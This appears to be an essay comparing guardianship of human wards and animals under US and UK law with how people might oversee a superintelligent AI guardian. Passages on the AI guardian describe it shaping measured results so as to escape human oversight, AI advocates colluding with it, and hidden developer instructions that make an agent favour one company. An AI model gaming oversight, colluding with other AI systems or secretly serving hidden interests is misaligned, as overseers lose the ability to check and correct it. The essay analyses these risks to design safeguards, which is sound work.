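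Blackstone also wrote that a guardian is "only a temporary parent", who must account to the ward, when the ward comes of age, for everything he has done. Children can do reasonably well with a voice and no veto partly because they will grow up, and because the adults who decide for them were once children themselves. Leah is 12, and her parents know that in six years she will be able to live where she likes, demand an explanation from them, and stop visiting if it is a bad one. The judge knows what it is like to be 12 and have adults decide where you live, and so did everyone who voted on the laws he applies.

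Neither half of this condition would hold under a superintelligent guardian. The baby in Hinton's analogy eventually catches up with its mother, but human children would not become the guardian's equals even as adults. The guardian might understand from human books and diaries how it feels to lose an argument with a parent, and this could make it gentler. But it would never have been in that position, and it would not expect its wards to become strong enough to hold it to account. Since people could not count on gaining a veto as they grew up, they would need one over at least some decisions from the start.

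## Who enforces the rights of those who cannot enforce their own

Like any other right, a veto protects people only if somebody can make the guardian respect it. Suppose that after her second stroke Ruth lives in a nursing home, where the staff strap her into a chair for most of the day because they are short-handed. Federal rules forbid American nursing homes to restrain residents for the staff's convenience. But Ruth cannot phone a lawyer or explain what is happening, and her brother trusts the home. Somebody else will have to enforce her right, and philosophers disagree about whether a right she cannot enforce herself is really hers.

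### Whose right it is

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that a right makes its holder "a small scale sovereign" over another person's duty. On this "will theory", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the owner of a computer has a right because she can let other people use it or forbid them to. Someone who has received a promise can insist on it or release the person who made it. Ruth can neither insist on the nursing home's duty nor release the home from it, so on the will theory she seems to have no right against the home, and infants, animals and people in comas have no rights at all. Hart answered that a representative can use these powers for people who can't, but if Ruth's representative is her brother, then he, not Ruth, controls the duty.

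The rival interest theory, which Neil MacCormick and Joseph Raz defended, holds that rights exist to protect interests. On Raz's definition, Ruth has a right if some aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason to put somebody else under a duty. Her interest in moving about is such a reason, whether or not she can complain. But the theory has trouble explaining why the right to a lottery prize belongs to the man with the winning ticket and not to his wife, who may also have a strong interest in the payout.

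The interest theory is still the better account of wards, because an infant plainly has a right not to be tortured. But *What Is the Will Theory of Rights?* notes that, for interest theorists, legal rights need not be enforceable, so Ruth could have a right that nobody can enforce. A guardian who understood people's interests better than they did could also claim to know better what their rights required. The will theory wrongly implies that Ruth has no rights, but it correctly identifies that she has lost the power to insist on them.

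### Who can insist for her

American law gives that power to several kinds of people. The details vary by state and by case, but the usual arrangements are these:

| Enforcer | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it may see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next friend | Volunteers, whom a court can turn away | The volunteer, a charity or unpaid lawyers | Whatever the other side must disclose in the lawsuit | A court ruling |
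| Guardian ad litem | The court hearing the case | The state, the parties or the ward's estate | Records the court opens to them | Nothing directly; advises the judge |
| Appointed counsel | The court | The state or the ward's estate | The case file and what the client confides | Answers from witnesses; an appeal |
| Protection and Advocacy agency | The state, under federal law | Mainly Congress, with some state and private money | Institutions, their residents and many records | Entry to institutions; court rulings |
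| Attorney general, for charities | Voters, in most states | The state | A charity's accounts and documents | Repayment or removal of trustees, through a court |

A next friend brings a lawsuit for someone who cannot bring it themselves. An old neighbour of Ruth's could sue the nursing home as her next friend. According to the encyclopedia entry *Next Friend*, the neighbour would be an officer of the court rather than a party to the case, with no control over Ruth's property and no further duties once the case ended.

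The U.S. Supreme Court considered who may go to court on another person's behalf in *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990). Ronald Gene Simmons had murdered 16 people and wanted nobody to appeal his death sentences. Jonas Whitmore, another prisoner on death row, tried to appeal as his next friend. The Court refused, because a next friend must show that the person is unable to go to court himself, and Simmons had understood his right to appeal and given it up. It wanted to keep out "uninvited meddlers", and it treated the appeal as Hart would have, as something Simmons controlled. Justice Marshall, dissenting, argued that society has its own interest in preventing wrongful executions, which no prisoner can waive. Arkansas's highest court had reversed 8 of the 19 death penalty cases it had reviewed since 1983.

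The Court also suggested that a next friend must be dedicated to the person's best interests and perhaps have a "significant relationship" with them. Requiring such a relationship can exclude the people who most need help. A federal court in North Carolina dismissed a suit brought on behalf of foster children because their next friends lacked one. In a brief supporting the children's appeal, the National Association of Counsel for Children (2026) and other groups called this a catch-22, since the children were suing over a system that cuts them off from the adults who know them. According to the children's complaint, a quarter of the hardest-to-place children had moved fifty times or more.

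Rhode Island's Child Advocate, a state official, had faced the same problem in *Sam M. Ex Rel. Elliott v. Carcieri*. She told the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the people closest to the foster children either had possible conflicts of interest or did not want to be involved, so she had looked for others. The state objected that the family court had already appointed guardians ad litem for the children. The First Circuit was right to let the suit proceed in 2010, because a guardian ad litem in a family case advises the judge on where one child should live, a role poorly suited to challenging how a state runs all its foster homes. Marshall had also seen the danger in *Whitmore*, where he could not believe that the Court would let a state execute an incompetent prisoner without an appeal just because nobody close to him had come forward.

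Being close to someone is not enough to enforce their rights in court. The Third Circuit turned away a daughter who wanted to act for her mother because the daughter had no lawyer.

If Ruth's case reached a court, a guardian ad litem would say what he thought was best for her, while appointed counsel would argue for what she wanted. A judge deciding on her dialysis could benefit from hearing both, because they might disagree. But a court wouldn't normally appoint either until there was a case, and somebody first has to find out that the staff are strapping Ruth to a chair.

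### The watchdogs who can walk in

Every US state has a Protection and Advocacy agency, usually a non-profit, whose lawyers can enter institutions and check how residents live. KFF Health News' *Disability Rights Lawyers Threatened With Budget Cuts, Reassignments* recounts that Congress created the system in the 1970s, after the television journalist Geraldo Rivera exposed abuses at a New York institution. Much of the work is small and practical. Isaac Schreier, a seven-year-old in Iowa whose bones break easily, needed a $3,500 adjustable wheelchair. His insurer refused to pay, and his father's appeal failed. Two lawyers from Disability Rights Iowa filed a new appeal citing the relevant Iowa rules and precedents, and the insurer paid. Maine's agency represented 1,198 clients in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Bangor Daily News' *As the ADA turns 35* (2025).

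These agencies often sue state governments, and because they do so with federal money, they are fairly independent of the states but not of the federal government. For the 2026 fiscal year, President Trump proposed cutting their federal funding from $148 million to $69 million. Congress kept it level instead, as TASH's *Washington Update* (2026) reported in February. In April the White House proposed cuts for 2027 that included 65 per cent of the funding for the programme for people with mental illness and all of the funding for three other programmes, according to NDRN's *What’s Going On With Disability Programs in the President’s Budget?* (2026).

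Other funding helps some agencies more than others. California's agency expected to lose about $6 million of its roughly $50 million budget under the 2026 proposal, but Mother Jones (2025) called that agency an outlier. In North Dakota, the state provides about 45 per cent of the agency's $8.6 million for 2025–27, according to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Protection and Advocacy Project*. State funding gives the agency some protection from federal cuts, but it also makes the agency depend on a government it may have to sue.

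A public enforcer can also change sides. In August 2026 the federal health department joined states that were suing it and asked the court to strike out part of its own disability-rights regulation. According to News From The States' *After states sue, Trump administration walks away from disability rights enforcement* (2026), the passage directed states to prioritise serving disabled people in their communities rather than in institutions. Mehta's *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026) reported that advocates responded by backing new legislation and working with states. They could do this because Congress, the states and the courts did not all answer to the President.

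Attorneys general protect charities for a similar reason. No particular orphan is entitled to sue the trustees of a charity for orphans, so the state's chief lawyer sues them instead. In 2002 the trust that funds the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania planned to sell its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale, which local people feared would put them out of work. The trustees dropped the plan. But the trust existed to benefit the school's pupils, who could not vote and might have been better off with the money in a wider range of investments.

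### A river and people not yet born

Christopher Stone, an American law professor, proposed extending this kind of representation in *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972). Standing is the right to bring a claim in court. If a factory poisons a river, the people downstream can usually sue only for their own losses, and they may accept a payment that leaves the river poisoned. Stone wanted courts to appoint a guardian who could sue in the river's name, with any compensation spent on restoring it.

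He hoped to influence a case about a ski resort that Disney planned in Mineral King, a valley in California. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in 1972 because it had not claimed that the resort would harm its own members. Justice Douglas cited Stone in dissent. The Club then amended its complaint to describe members who used the valley, and Congress added the valley to a national park in 1978. Mineral King was saved without standing of its own. (Lawyers have since tried to get standing for animals, mostly without success.)

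New Zealand came much closer to Stone's idea with the Te Awa Tupua Act of 2017, which made the Whanganui River a legal person. Two people act for it, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in the river and the other by the government. They have influenced the rebuilding of the port at the river's mouth. But the Act left existing rights in place, so a power company can keep diverting water from the headwaters until its permits expire.

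Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, whom Welsh ministers appoint and fund. The commissioner can review how public bodies make decisions and recommend changes, which those bodies must follow unless they have a good reason not to. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the First Minister cancelled it in 2019. He cited its cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to know how much difference she made. When parents used the Act that created her office to challenge a school closure, a High Court judge treated the duty it imposes as a general aspiration and refused to let the claim proceed.

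Neither the river nor future people can point out their representatives' mistakes. These arrangements can still protect them because other people can check much of the representatives' work. Anyone with the right equipment can measure the river's oxygen, and an economist can dispute a forecast of motorway traffic. The power company may know more about dams than the river's guardians do, but the guardians can hire an engineer who knows as much.

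### When every check needs the same ability

Hiring an engineer would not be enough against a superintelligence. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. He sets six tests for any authority:

- **Legitimacy:** can citizens understand and accept the reasons for its power?
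- **Accountability:** must it explain itself and face sanctions?
- **Corrigibility:** can people correct it or shut it down?
- **Non-domination:** can people effectively contest its decisions, even if it never abuses its power?
- **Subsidiarity:** does it handle only what smaller or more local bodies cannot?
- **Resilience:** can society cope if it fails?

Rost applies the tests to a superintelligence that tries to do its job, has a limited mandate, and must have that mandate renewed regularly. It fails four of them because of the gap in ability between it and people, not because of bad design. It fails on legitimacy because people cannot assess reasons they cannot follow, and on non-domination because they cannot effectively contest its decisions. Subsidiarity erodes because the machine keeps outperforming local governments, which keep handing it more work. Resilience suffers because everything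 comes to depend on one system. Rost thinks better institutions might fix subsidiarity and resilience, but that legitimacy and non-domination need new political theory, and that accountability and corrigibility depend on technical progress.

He also finds that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination tend to fail together. In human institutions they are separate checks. A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer questions from legislators, who can replace its governor. But all three checks fail if nobody can evaluate the authority, because people need that ability to understand its reasons, judge its performance and contest its decisions.

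Suppose a neighbour, an inspector and an accountant all watch Ruth's nursing home, and each misses 40 per cent of abuses. The neighbour notices bruises, the inspector reads medicine charts and the accountant checks the accounts. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same abuse only 6.4 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they always miss the same abuses, together they still miss 40 per cent, no better than the neighbour alone.

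A superintelligent guardian would probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 30 per cent of its abuses are too subtle for any human to recognise, and each checker independently misses one in seven of the rest. Each checker still misses 40 per cent overall, but together they miss just over 30 per cent, and adding a thousand more human checkers could not bring that below 30.

Critics could say that Rost rigged the result, since a ruler that nobody can understand is bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, which is true of his examples but only partly answers the objection. A better reply is that people want to catch abuses whatever they think of democracy.

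The more serious doubt is how many abuses would be beyond human understanding. People could notice that their children were hungry without following a guardian's reasoning. Rost accepts that people can sometimes judge an authority by its results, as they judge a central bank by inflation. But he points out that a superintelligence could predict which results people would measure, then shape those results. Human oversight would therefore work best against crude harms, and worst against a guardian that kept every published statistic good while slowly making people more dependent on it.

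### Giving AI a duty of loyalty

Some researchers want AI systems or their makers to owe people the same kind of duty that Ruth's brother owes her. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that an AI agent should put its user's interests first, avoid self-dealing, and tell the user what they need to know to give informed consent. Each agent's identity would be tied to a legal entity with humans behind it, so that an injured person could find somebody to sue. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) argues that chatbots with access to people's private lives should meet the standard expected of a lawyer or a surgeon.

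Even users of ordinary AI systems need someone to enforce their rights. A company that offers an AI travel agent could secretly instruct it to favour one hotel chain, and a customer who asked for the best room in Lisbon would not know. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that such hidden instructions could breach the duty of loyalty that a human agent owes.

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) puts the duty on the developer because the developer decides how the system behaves and can change it at any time. He lists duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. A developer could breach them by training a companion chatbot to keep people talking longer than is good for them, even if a particular user comes to no harm. Users could not discover this themselves because they see neither the training data nor the company's tests.

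Placing the duty on the developer makes more sense for now, because a court can order a company to hand over its hidden instructions and pay damages. But this works only while the developer can control the AI and is itself subject to the court's power. Rost observes that a fiduciary relationship requires that people can judge their fiduciary's performance and end the arrangement, even if they did not choose the fiduciary. Even if a superintelligent guardian owed humanity every duty on Lange's list, people would have no way to enforce those duties.

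Another question is who is owed this loyalty. An assistant perfectly loyal to one user may help him take advantage of everyone else. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work, but a guardian of all humanity would face them every day.

### AI systems as advocates

If humans cannot evaluate a superintelligence, perhaps another AI could do it for them. Rost suggests that any workable arrangement would need several AIs checking each other, though he does not analyse one in detail. The AI advocate's job would be to find what the guardian had done wrong and explain it to people, without having to govern anything itself.

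Suppose the guardian redesigns a region's water supply, and every human engineer who examines the plan approves it. The advocate notices that in ten years the pumps will need a part that only the guardian can make. The engineers might never have found this among a million pages of drawings, but they can confirm it in an afternoon once they know where to look. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei also relied on flaws being easier to check than to find when they proposed in 2018 that two AIs debate in front of a human judge. In the invented numbers above, an advocate like this could reduce the 30 per cent of abuses that no human would recognise unaided.

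An AI advocate would help less where people could not check what it or the guardian said. If the guardian said that the advocate had misunderstood the chemistry, and the advocate said that the guardian was lying, a human judge might have to choose whichever sounded more convincing. The two systems could also share blind spots if the same company had trained both on much the same data, so the advocate's agreement would prove very little. Or they might make a deal with each other, like a lawyer who settles a child's case for too little because the other side has offered to pay his fees promptly.

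Even an honest and capable advocate would need protection. Cuts to the agencies that inspect nursing homes could leave them with their legal powers but no staff to use them. A guardian that controlled the world's electricity and computer chips could similarly disable an AI advocate by cutting off its supply. Giving the advocate enough power to defend itself would mean creating a second superintelligence able to fight the first, with humans caught between them. It seems better to take a more modest approach, in which different developers build several advocates before any AI holds decisive power, run them on hardware the guardian does not control, and reward them for finding faults that humans can confirm. This might also fail, but it is the only proposal here that addresses the gap in ability.

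Even among humans, willing enforcers are not always enough. In 1966 the International Court of Justice held that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right to make South Africa answer for its treatment of the people of South West Africa. To enforce a ward's rights successfully, an enforcer must also be independent of the guardian and able to judge it. Ruth's neighbour and the agency lawyer who walks into the nursing home can meet both conditions, because the nursing home does not employ them and anyone can see that a woman is strapped to a chair. Humans might be independent of a superintelligent guardian but would often be unable to judge it, and they would struggle to know whether an AI advocate that could judge it was independent. Both conditions could still be met for abuses that an advocate could make plain to people, provided that the guardian could not switch the advocate off.

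## Protection without a voice in court: animal welfare law

Ruth's neighbour could sue the nursing home in Ruth's name because Ruth has rights, even though she can no longer use them herself. An elephant or a pig has no such rights. Many countries make it a crime to mistreat animals, but a keeper who breaks the law is accountable to the state rather than to the animal. The animal's welfare depends on what lawmakers chose to forbid and how hard officials try to enforce the law.

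### What makes suffering necessary

The UK's *Animal Welfare Act 2006* protects vertebrates in England and Wales, and ministers may add other animals once scientific evidence shows that they can suffer. Section 4 makes it an offence to cause unnecessary suffering to a domesticated or captive animal, punishable by up to five years in prison. Section 9 requires whoever is responsible for an animal to take reasonable steps to meet its needs, including a suitable diet, a suitable place to live and the chance to behave normally. Prosecutors don't have to prove suffering under section 9, so an inspector can act over a dog in a filthy yard before it falls ill. After a conviction, the court can take the animal away and ban the offender from keeping others, much as a judge could dismiss Ruth's brother.

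Most of what the *Animal Welfare Act 2006* permits depends on the word "unnecessary". A court considers whether the person could reasonably have avoided or reduced the suffering, whether the conduct had a legitimate purpose, whether the suffering was proportionate to that purpose, and whether a reasonably competent and humane person would have done the same. Defra's explanatory notes to the Act give the example of a police horse hurt during a riot, whose suffering may well be necessary because the police were protecting people and property.

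Someone who keeps a pet pig in a metal frame too narrow for her to turn round is very likely committing an offence. But regulations from 2007 let an English farmer keep a sow in such a frame, called a farrowing crate, from shortly before she gives birth until her piglets are weaned. The crate helps stop her crushing the piglets and takes up less room than a pen where she could move about. Under section 9, the court must consider any lawful purpose for which someone keeps an animal. Defra says that a lawful purpose is not a complete defence, but that there would not normally be an offence where complying with regulations inevitably causes suffering.

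Both pigs need to turn round, but the law treats them differently because people want different things from them. An American nursing home may not strap Ruth to a chair to save on staff, but saving space and labour is an accepted reason for confining a sow. In practice, the Act forbids suffering that serves no accepted purpose or exceeds what the purpose requires. A farmer who kicks the sow in her crate commits a crime because the kick serves no accepted purpose.

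This is still real protection, and lawmakers can strengthen it by changing which practices they accept. In 1999, Britain banned sow stalls, which confined sows throughout pregnancy. Much of the detail, however, is in non-binding codes of practice. The code for pigs is 54 pages long, according to *One Billion Crimes* (2023), but breaking it can at most be used as evidence of an offence.

The Act also makes exemptions for other human interests. It does not apply to lawful experiments under a separate 1986 statute, or to anything that happens in the normal course of fishing. Killing an animal humanely is not an offence under section 4 or section 9, even if the animal is healthy. The Crown must obey the Act but cannot be criminally liable for breaking it. Parliament gave extra protection to animals that work for the state. For example, a burglar who stabs a police dog cannot plead that he was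 protecting himself, as long as the officer was using the dog reasonably.

### Who inspects, and what happens next

Congress passed the American Animal Welfare Act in 1966 to stop thieves from selling stolen pets to laboratories. It now covers research, exhibition, transport and commercial breeding. It excludes cold-blooded animals, farm animals not used in research, and birds, rats and mice bred for research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Enforcement of the Animal Welfare Act* (2025). PETA's *Rats, Mice, and Birds Deserve Protection Under the Animal Welfare Act* estimates that rats, mice and birds are about 95 per cent of all laboratory animals. PETA is a campaign group, but even a much lower figure would mean that the Act excludes most laboratory animals. The Act protects laboratory hamsters but not rats bred for research. No difference in their capacity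 to suffer explains this, though laboratories do use far more rats.

The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture (USDA), enforces the Act. According to APHIS's *Animal Welfare Act Enforcement*, its inspectors arrive unannounced and typically give a facility a deadline to correct any problems. If the facility misses the deadline, APHIS can send a warning, offer a settlement in which the facility pays a penalty, or bring a formal case before one of the department's own judges.

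The results changed sharply between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service and APHIS's *Enforcement Summaries*, except for the 2025 figures on inspections and facilities. Those come from the American Kennel Club's *Current Animal Welfare Act* (2026), which took them from the department's budget request.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed or registered facilities | about 17,500 | about 16,500 |
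| Inspections | about 9,700 | about 9,800 |
| Official warnings | 134 | 275 |
| Penalties paid in settlements | $461,675 | none |
| Penalties ordered in formal cases | $606,583 | $5,500 |
| Licences suspended or revoked | 16 | 3 |

Inspectors made about as many visits as before, but penalties fell by more than 99 per cent. In the same year, APHIS won an order for $210,000 against someone who had moved horses between states without proper documents and might have spread a disease. That was 38 times the combined penalties in all animal welfare cases in the country.

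Better behaviour does not explain the fall. The department reported that about 97 per cent of sites were "substantially compliant" at routine inspections in 2025. But its inspector general reported that year that 80 per cent of the dog breeders audited had at least one violation, and that APHIS had not inspected 95 per cent of them on its risk-based schedule. The number of warnings also doubled.

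Campaigners blame a court ruling for a fall in fines under the Animal Welfare Act. In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, in June 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury before the government can fine them. The USDA's judges also sit without juries. According to Courthouse News' *Study says Supreme Court ruling led to less Animal Welfare Act enforcement* (2025), the Animal Welfare Institute counted 63 fines in the 15 months before the ruling and five in the roughly 16 months after it. The law professor Delcianna Winders thinks the ruling should not apply to animal welfare cases, because juries heard fraud cases when the United States was founded, while animal welfare violations did not yet exist. A federal court in North Carolina took a similar view of fines for mistreating horses.

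*Jarkesy* cannot be the whole explanation. APHIS can settle cases without a judge, and in fiscal 2025 it collected $791,422 in settlements over agricultural imports and passengers' baggage. Staff shortages may also have contributed, since the number of inspectors and their supervisors fell from 130 to 115 by March 2025. Faunalytics' *Trends In Animal Welfare Act Enforcement In The United States* cautions that the evidence shows only correlations. But inspections continued, so much of the change seems to come from a choice about what to do with their results. In 2024, Alpha Genesis, which keeps monkeys for research, received its third official warning in ten years, after the preventable deaths of 22 monkeys.

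The government then changed direction. On 18 February 2026, four cabinet members announced a drive to enforce the Act, as Patel reported in *What New Animal Welfare Enforcement Push Means For Cos* (2026). Nine days later, the Justice Department obtained a restraining order against K&M Pets, a dealer it accused of turning inspectors away and falsifying records, according to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Agencies Ordered to Prioritize Animal Welfare Enforcement*. Humane World for Animals' *USDA cracked down nine puppy mills since Horrible Hundred report* lists three dealers whose licences the USDA temporarily suspended and three who received warnings. But by May, a House committee was encouraging the USDA to work "collaboratively" with licensees who broke the rules, the Humane World Action Fund (2026) reported. The animals' needs had not changed in those two years, and the animals could not object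 when enforcement weakened.

### Trying to get into court

If officials do not act, a private person can sometimes sue, but usually only over an injury to himself. Marc Jurnove repeatedly visited a zoo on Long Island and was upset by how it kept its primates, including a chimpanzee housed alone. In *ALDF v. Glickman* (1998), a federal appeals court let him challenge the Department of Agriculture's rules on primates because he had a personal interest in seeing the animals live in humane conditions. Another panel of the same court upheld the rules two years later. Even if Jurnove had won, his case would not have helped a monkey in a laboratory that admits no visitors.

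In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a lawyer sued in the name of all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises over the US Navy's use of sonar. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the Constitution allows Congress to let animals sue, but that Congress had not done so.

The Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, therefore turned to habeas corpus, a centuries-old procedure for freeing people from unlawful detention. In New York, the procedure does not depend on a statute. The group's best-known client was Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years and in later years was kept apart from the zoo's only other elephant. The group wanted her moved to a sanctuary. It did not claim that the zoo had broken any welfare law, and the zoo did not seriously dispute that elephants are self-aware and have long memories and empathy.

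New York's highest court ruled against Happy in June 2022, by five to two. DiFiore, writing for the majority in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), held that habeas corpus protects humans because they are human, however intelligent another species may be. She added that animals cannot bear legal duties, and that the group was asking to move Happy to a different kind of confinement, not to free her. She also warned that a ruling for Happy would have an "enormous destabilizing impact on modern society". Cows, pigs and chickens, which people keep in much tighter spaces, might then challenge their confinement too, and courts would have no clear standard for deciding which animals could sue.

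Judge Wilson replied in dissent that courts had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people who were still legally property. He thought the majority had confused the ability to grant rights with the ability to hold them, and wanted a court to weigh Happy's interest in liberty against the zoo's interest in keeping her. Judge Rivera, also dissenting, called her captivity "an affront to a civilized society", as E&E News reported.

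Wilson has the stronger argument about duties, since an infant has rights and no duties. He also cited a habeas case in which a court moved a child from her father's control to someone else's custody, which weakens the objection that Happy would only exchange one confinement for another. The majority's worry about consequences is harder to answer, because judges are badly placed to redesign farming one petition at a time, and elected lawmakers could do it with more information. But this is an argument about what people would lose. The majority used the tighter confinement of pigs and chickens as a reason for rejecting the elephant's petition, when it might have been a reason to look into how farmers treat them.

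In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), a case about five elderly African elephants, the Colorado Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the state's habeas statute covers only a "person", and that lawmakers would have said so plainly if they had meant to include animals. The trial judge had to assume that the Nonhuman Rights Project's factual claims were true, and so accepted that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary. This did not change the outcome, because the zoo was holding them lawfully. If a judge found that Ruth would be better off in another home, that finding would weigh heavily in her case.

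The trial judge also refused to let the group act as the elephants' next friend, because it had not shown that it could speak for them better than the zoo could. This left the elephants' interests to the zoo, which they would have been suing.

### An advocate in the courtroom

In 2016 Connecticut adopted a more modest way to give animals a voice in court. "Desmond's Law" lets a judge appoint a volunteer lawyer or supervised law student as an advocate in cruelty cases involving dogs and cats. It is named after a dog whose owner killed him and avoided a conviction through a programme for first offenders. The advocate officially represents "the interests of justice" rather than the animal. Advocates can read records, interview vets and recommend a sentence, but they cannot start a case that prosecutors have declined to bring.

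The role resembles that of a guardian ad litem and is useful because a busy prosecutor may never call the vet. It was also politically easy to create, since it didn't threaten farmers or laboratories. New York similarly lets divorce judges consider a pet's best interests, as DiFiore noted in Happy's case. When two people want the same dog and have equally good claims, the judge can put the dog's welfare first without denying anything to humans as a group.

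### Three proposals for a better status

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in the early 2000s that private individuals should be able to sue in an animal's name to enforce the laws that already protect it. An animal charity could then have taken Alpha Genesis to court over the 22 monkeys without waiting for a fourth warning. Similarly, anyone in England can already bring a private prosecution, and the RSPCA, an animal charity, has long used this power against cruelty. Under Sunstein's proposal, an animal would still be property, but a representative could enforce whatever legal protections it had. This would not help the sow in a lawful crate, because the law gives her very little protection.

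Gary Francione thinks enforcement is the wrong place to start. In *Animals, Property, and the Law* (1995), he argued that the law only appears to balance an animal's interests against its owner's, because the animal is property and the owner nearly always wins. He wants animals to have a basic right not to be property. Because he thinks domesticated animals can never escape dependence on people, he would care for those already alive but stop breeding them.

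Francione's diagnosis fits the farrowing crate and Happy's case well. His remedy is far less attractive if we imagine humans in the animals' place. He would have people treat the animals now living kindly but stop breeding them, so that the dependence ends with the present generation. A guardian that reasoned this way about humans might care for everyone now living and discourage them from having children.

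Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka rejected that conclusion in *Zoopolis* (2011). They argued that people brought domesticated animals into human society and now owe them membership in it, and that depending on others is no reason to deny someone citizenship. Drawing on work about people with severe intellectual disabilities, they proposed that humans who know an animal well should learn what it wants from how it behaves. If a dog always pulls towards the river rather than the park, its walker can treat that as a preference, as Ruth's friends did when she pushed away the picture of a needle. Animal citizens would have a right to live where they do, a claim to health care, and representatives to put their interests to governments.

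Of the three proposals, citizenship offers the most to a being that will never be independent, because it treats dependence as a normal part of belonging to a society. It would suit humans even better than it suits dogs, since humans could say what they wanted. But the interpreters would still belong to the stronger species, and animals cannot vote out a representative who misreads them. Donaldson and Kymlicka, like Francione, also want people to stop killing animals for meat. Sunstein's plan to enforce existing laws would require much less of people and is much closer to what legislatures have been willing to pass.

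Human fondness for animals has not closed this gap. Many people who would be horrified to see someone kick a pig also eat bacon from pigs that spent their lives indoors. Protection for those who have no claim of their own works only when it does not conflict with something the stronger party badly wants.

A superintelligent guardian would mean well and would not want to eat people, but it could still have purposes that would seriously harm some of them. It might want a populated valley for a power station, or want to test a risky drug on a thousand people to save a million. If it applied a test like the one in section 4, it would decide which purposes were legitimate and how much suffering was proportionate to them. The condition would probably hold for protections that required little of the guardian, such as food, shelter and freedom from casual cruelty. For protections that required more,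 it would depend on what else the guardian wanted.

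## How guardians exploit wards: abuse of adult guardianship and its reform

Unlike the elephants, Ruth is a legal person, and a court supervises her guardian. Some American guardians have still drained the savings of people like her, much as guardians in Oklahoma took the wealth of Osage oil owners a century ago.

Nobody knows how often guardians exploit their wards, or even how many Americans have guardians. The usual figures, 1.3 million active guardianships and conservatorships of adults with at least $50 billion in assets, are estimates by the National Center for State Courts, a non-profit that compiles court statistics. Boyko (2018) presented them on its behalf in *Written Testimony to the U.S. Senate Special Committee on Aging* and called the quality of the national data "highly problematic".

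An earlier estimate shows how rough such figures are. Uekert and Van Duizend, in *Adult Guardianships*, could find counts of open cases for only three states and the District of Columbia, ranging from 362 to 1,440 per 100,000 adults. They applied the average to the whole country and estimated 1.5 million cases, but warned that the true number could be below 1 million or above 3 million.

Many courts have lost track of their wards. A vice president of the National Center for State Courts told a Senate subcommittee that a review of more than 55,000 guardianship cases in Texas found over 5,000 wards who had died without the guardian telling the judge. Required reports were missing in 40 per cent of the cases. *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023) surveyed state court offices and found at least 14 that could readily count their guardianship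 cases. None of the officials interviewed for it could give a figure for confirmed abuse by guardians.

### How an estate disappears

Suppose Ruth has her first stroke while her brother is abroad, and the hospital needs her bed. A professional guardian asks a judge for an emergency order because Ruth cannot safely go home. The judge signs it that day. Ruth is not in court, and nobody has told her brother.

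Some weeks later the court considers a permanent order. By then the professional has already taken charge and moved Ruth to a nursing home across town, so the hearing seems a formality. The Los Angeles Times examined more than 2,400 cases that California's professional conservators had handled since 1997. According to a summary by IRE, an organisation of investigative journalists, courts had entrusted more than 500 older people to for-profit conservators without their consent, at hearings that lasted minutes. A committee of Utah's courts wrote in 2009 that the state took away an adult's right to decide "with all the procedural rigor of processing a traffic ticket".

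The guardian now sells Ruth's house, which leaves her with $400,000 in total. Her nursing home costs $72,000 a year and her pension brings in $30,000, so she would have to spend $42,000 a year of her savings under any guardian. Her brother would have charged nothing. The professional bills ten hours a month at $150 an hour, or $18,000 a year. Her lawyer charges $12,000 a year to prepare the accounts and ask the court to approve the fees, and a company that belongs to her husband charges $24,000 to send Ruth a companion. Ignoring interest, these invented figures give the following balances:

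| End of year | With her brother | With the professional |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $358,000 | $304,000 |
| 2 | $316,000 | $208,000 |
| 3 | $274,000 | $112,000 |
| 4 | $232,000 | $16,000 |
| 5 | $190,000 | nothing |

Under the professional guardian, Ruth runs out of money two months into the fifth year. Every payment has an invoice, and most of the invoices look reasonable on their own, since somebody had to prepare the accounts and Ruth may have enjoyed the company. If her brother comes home in the second year and tries to help her by objecting, the guardian's lawyer might bill Ruth's estate another $20,000 for opposing him, and her money would run out two and a half months sooner.

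The guardian also writes the account that the court is supposed to check. Boyko told the Senate that some courts do not record whether accounts have arrived, and approve them without examining them. *Patterns of Court Monitoring of Guardianship Practice in Iowa* (Swenson, 2020) found that in over half of a sample of Iowa guardianships, the guardian had at some point failed to file required medical paperwork on time.

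Relatives who visit could notice problems the court misses, but a guardian can often decide who visits. One conservator in the Los Angeles Times investigation moved a 95-year-old woman to a care home and refused for a month to tell the woman's daughter where her mother was.

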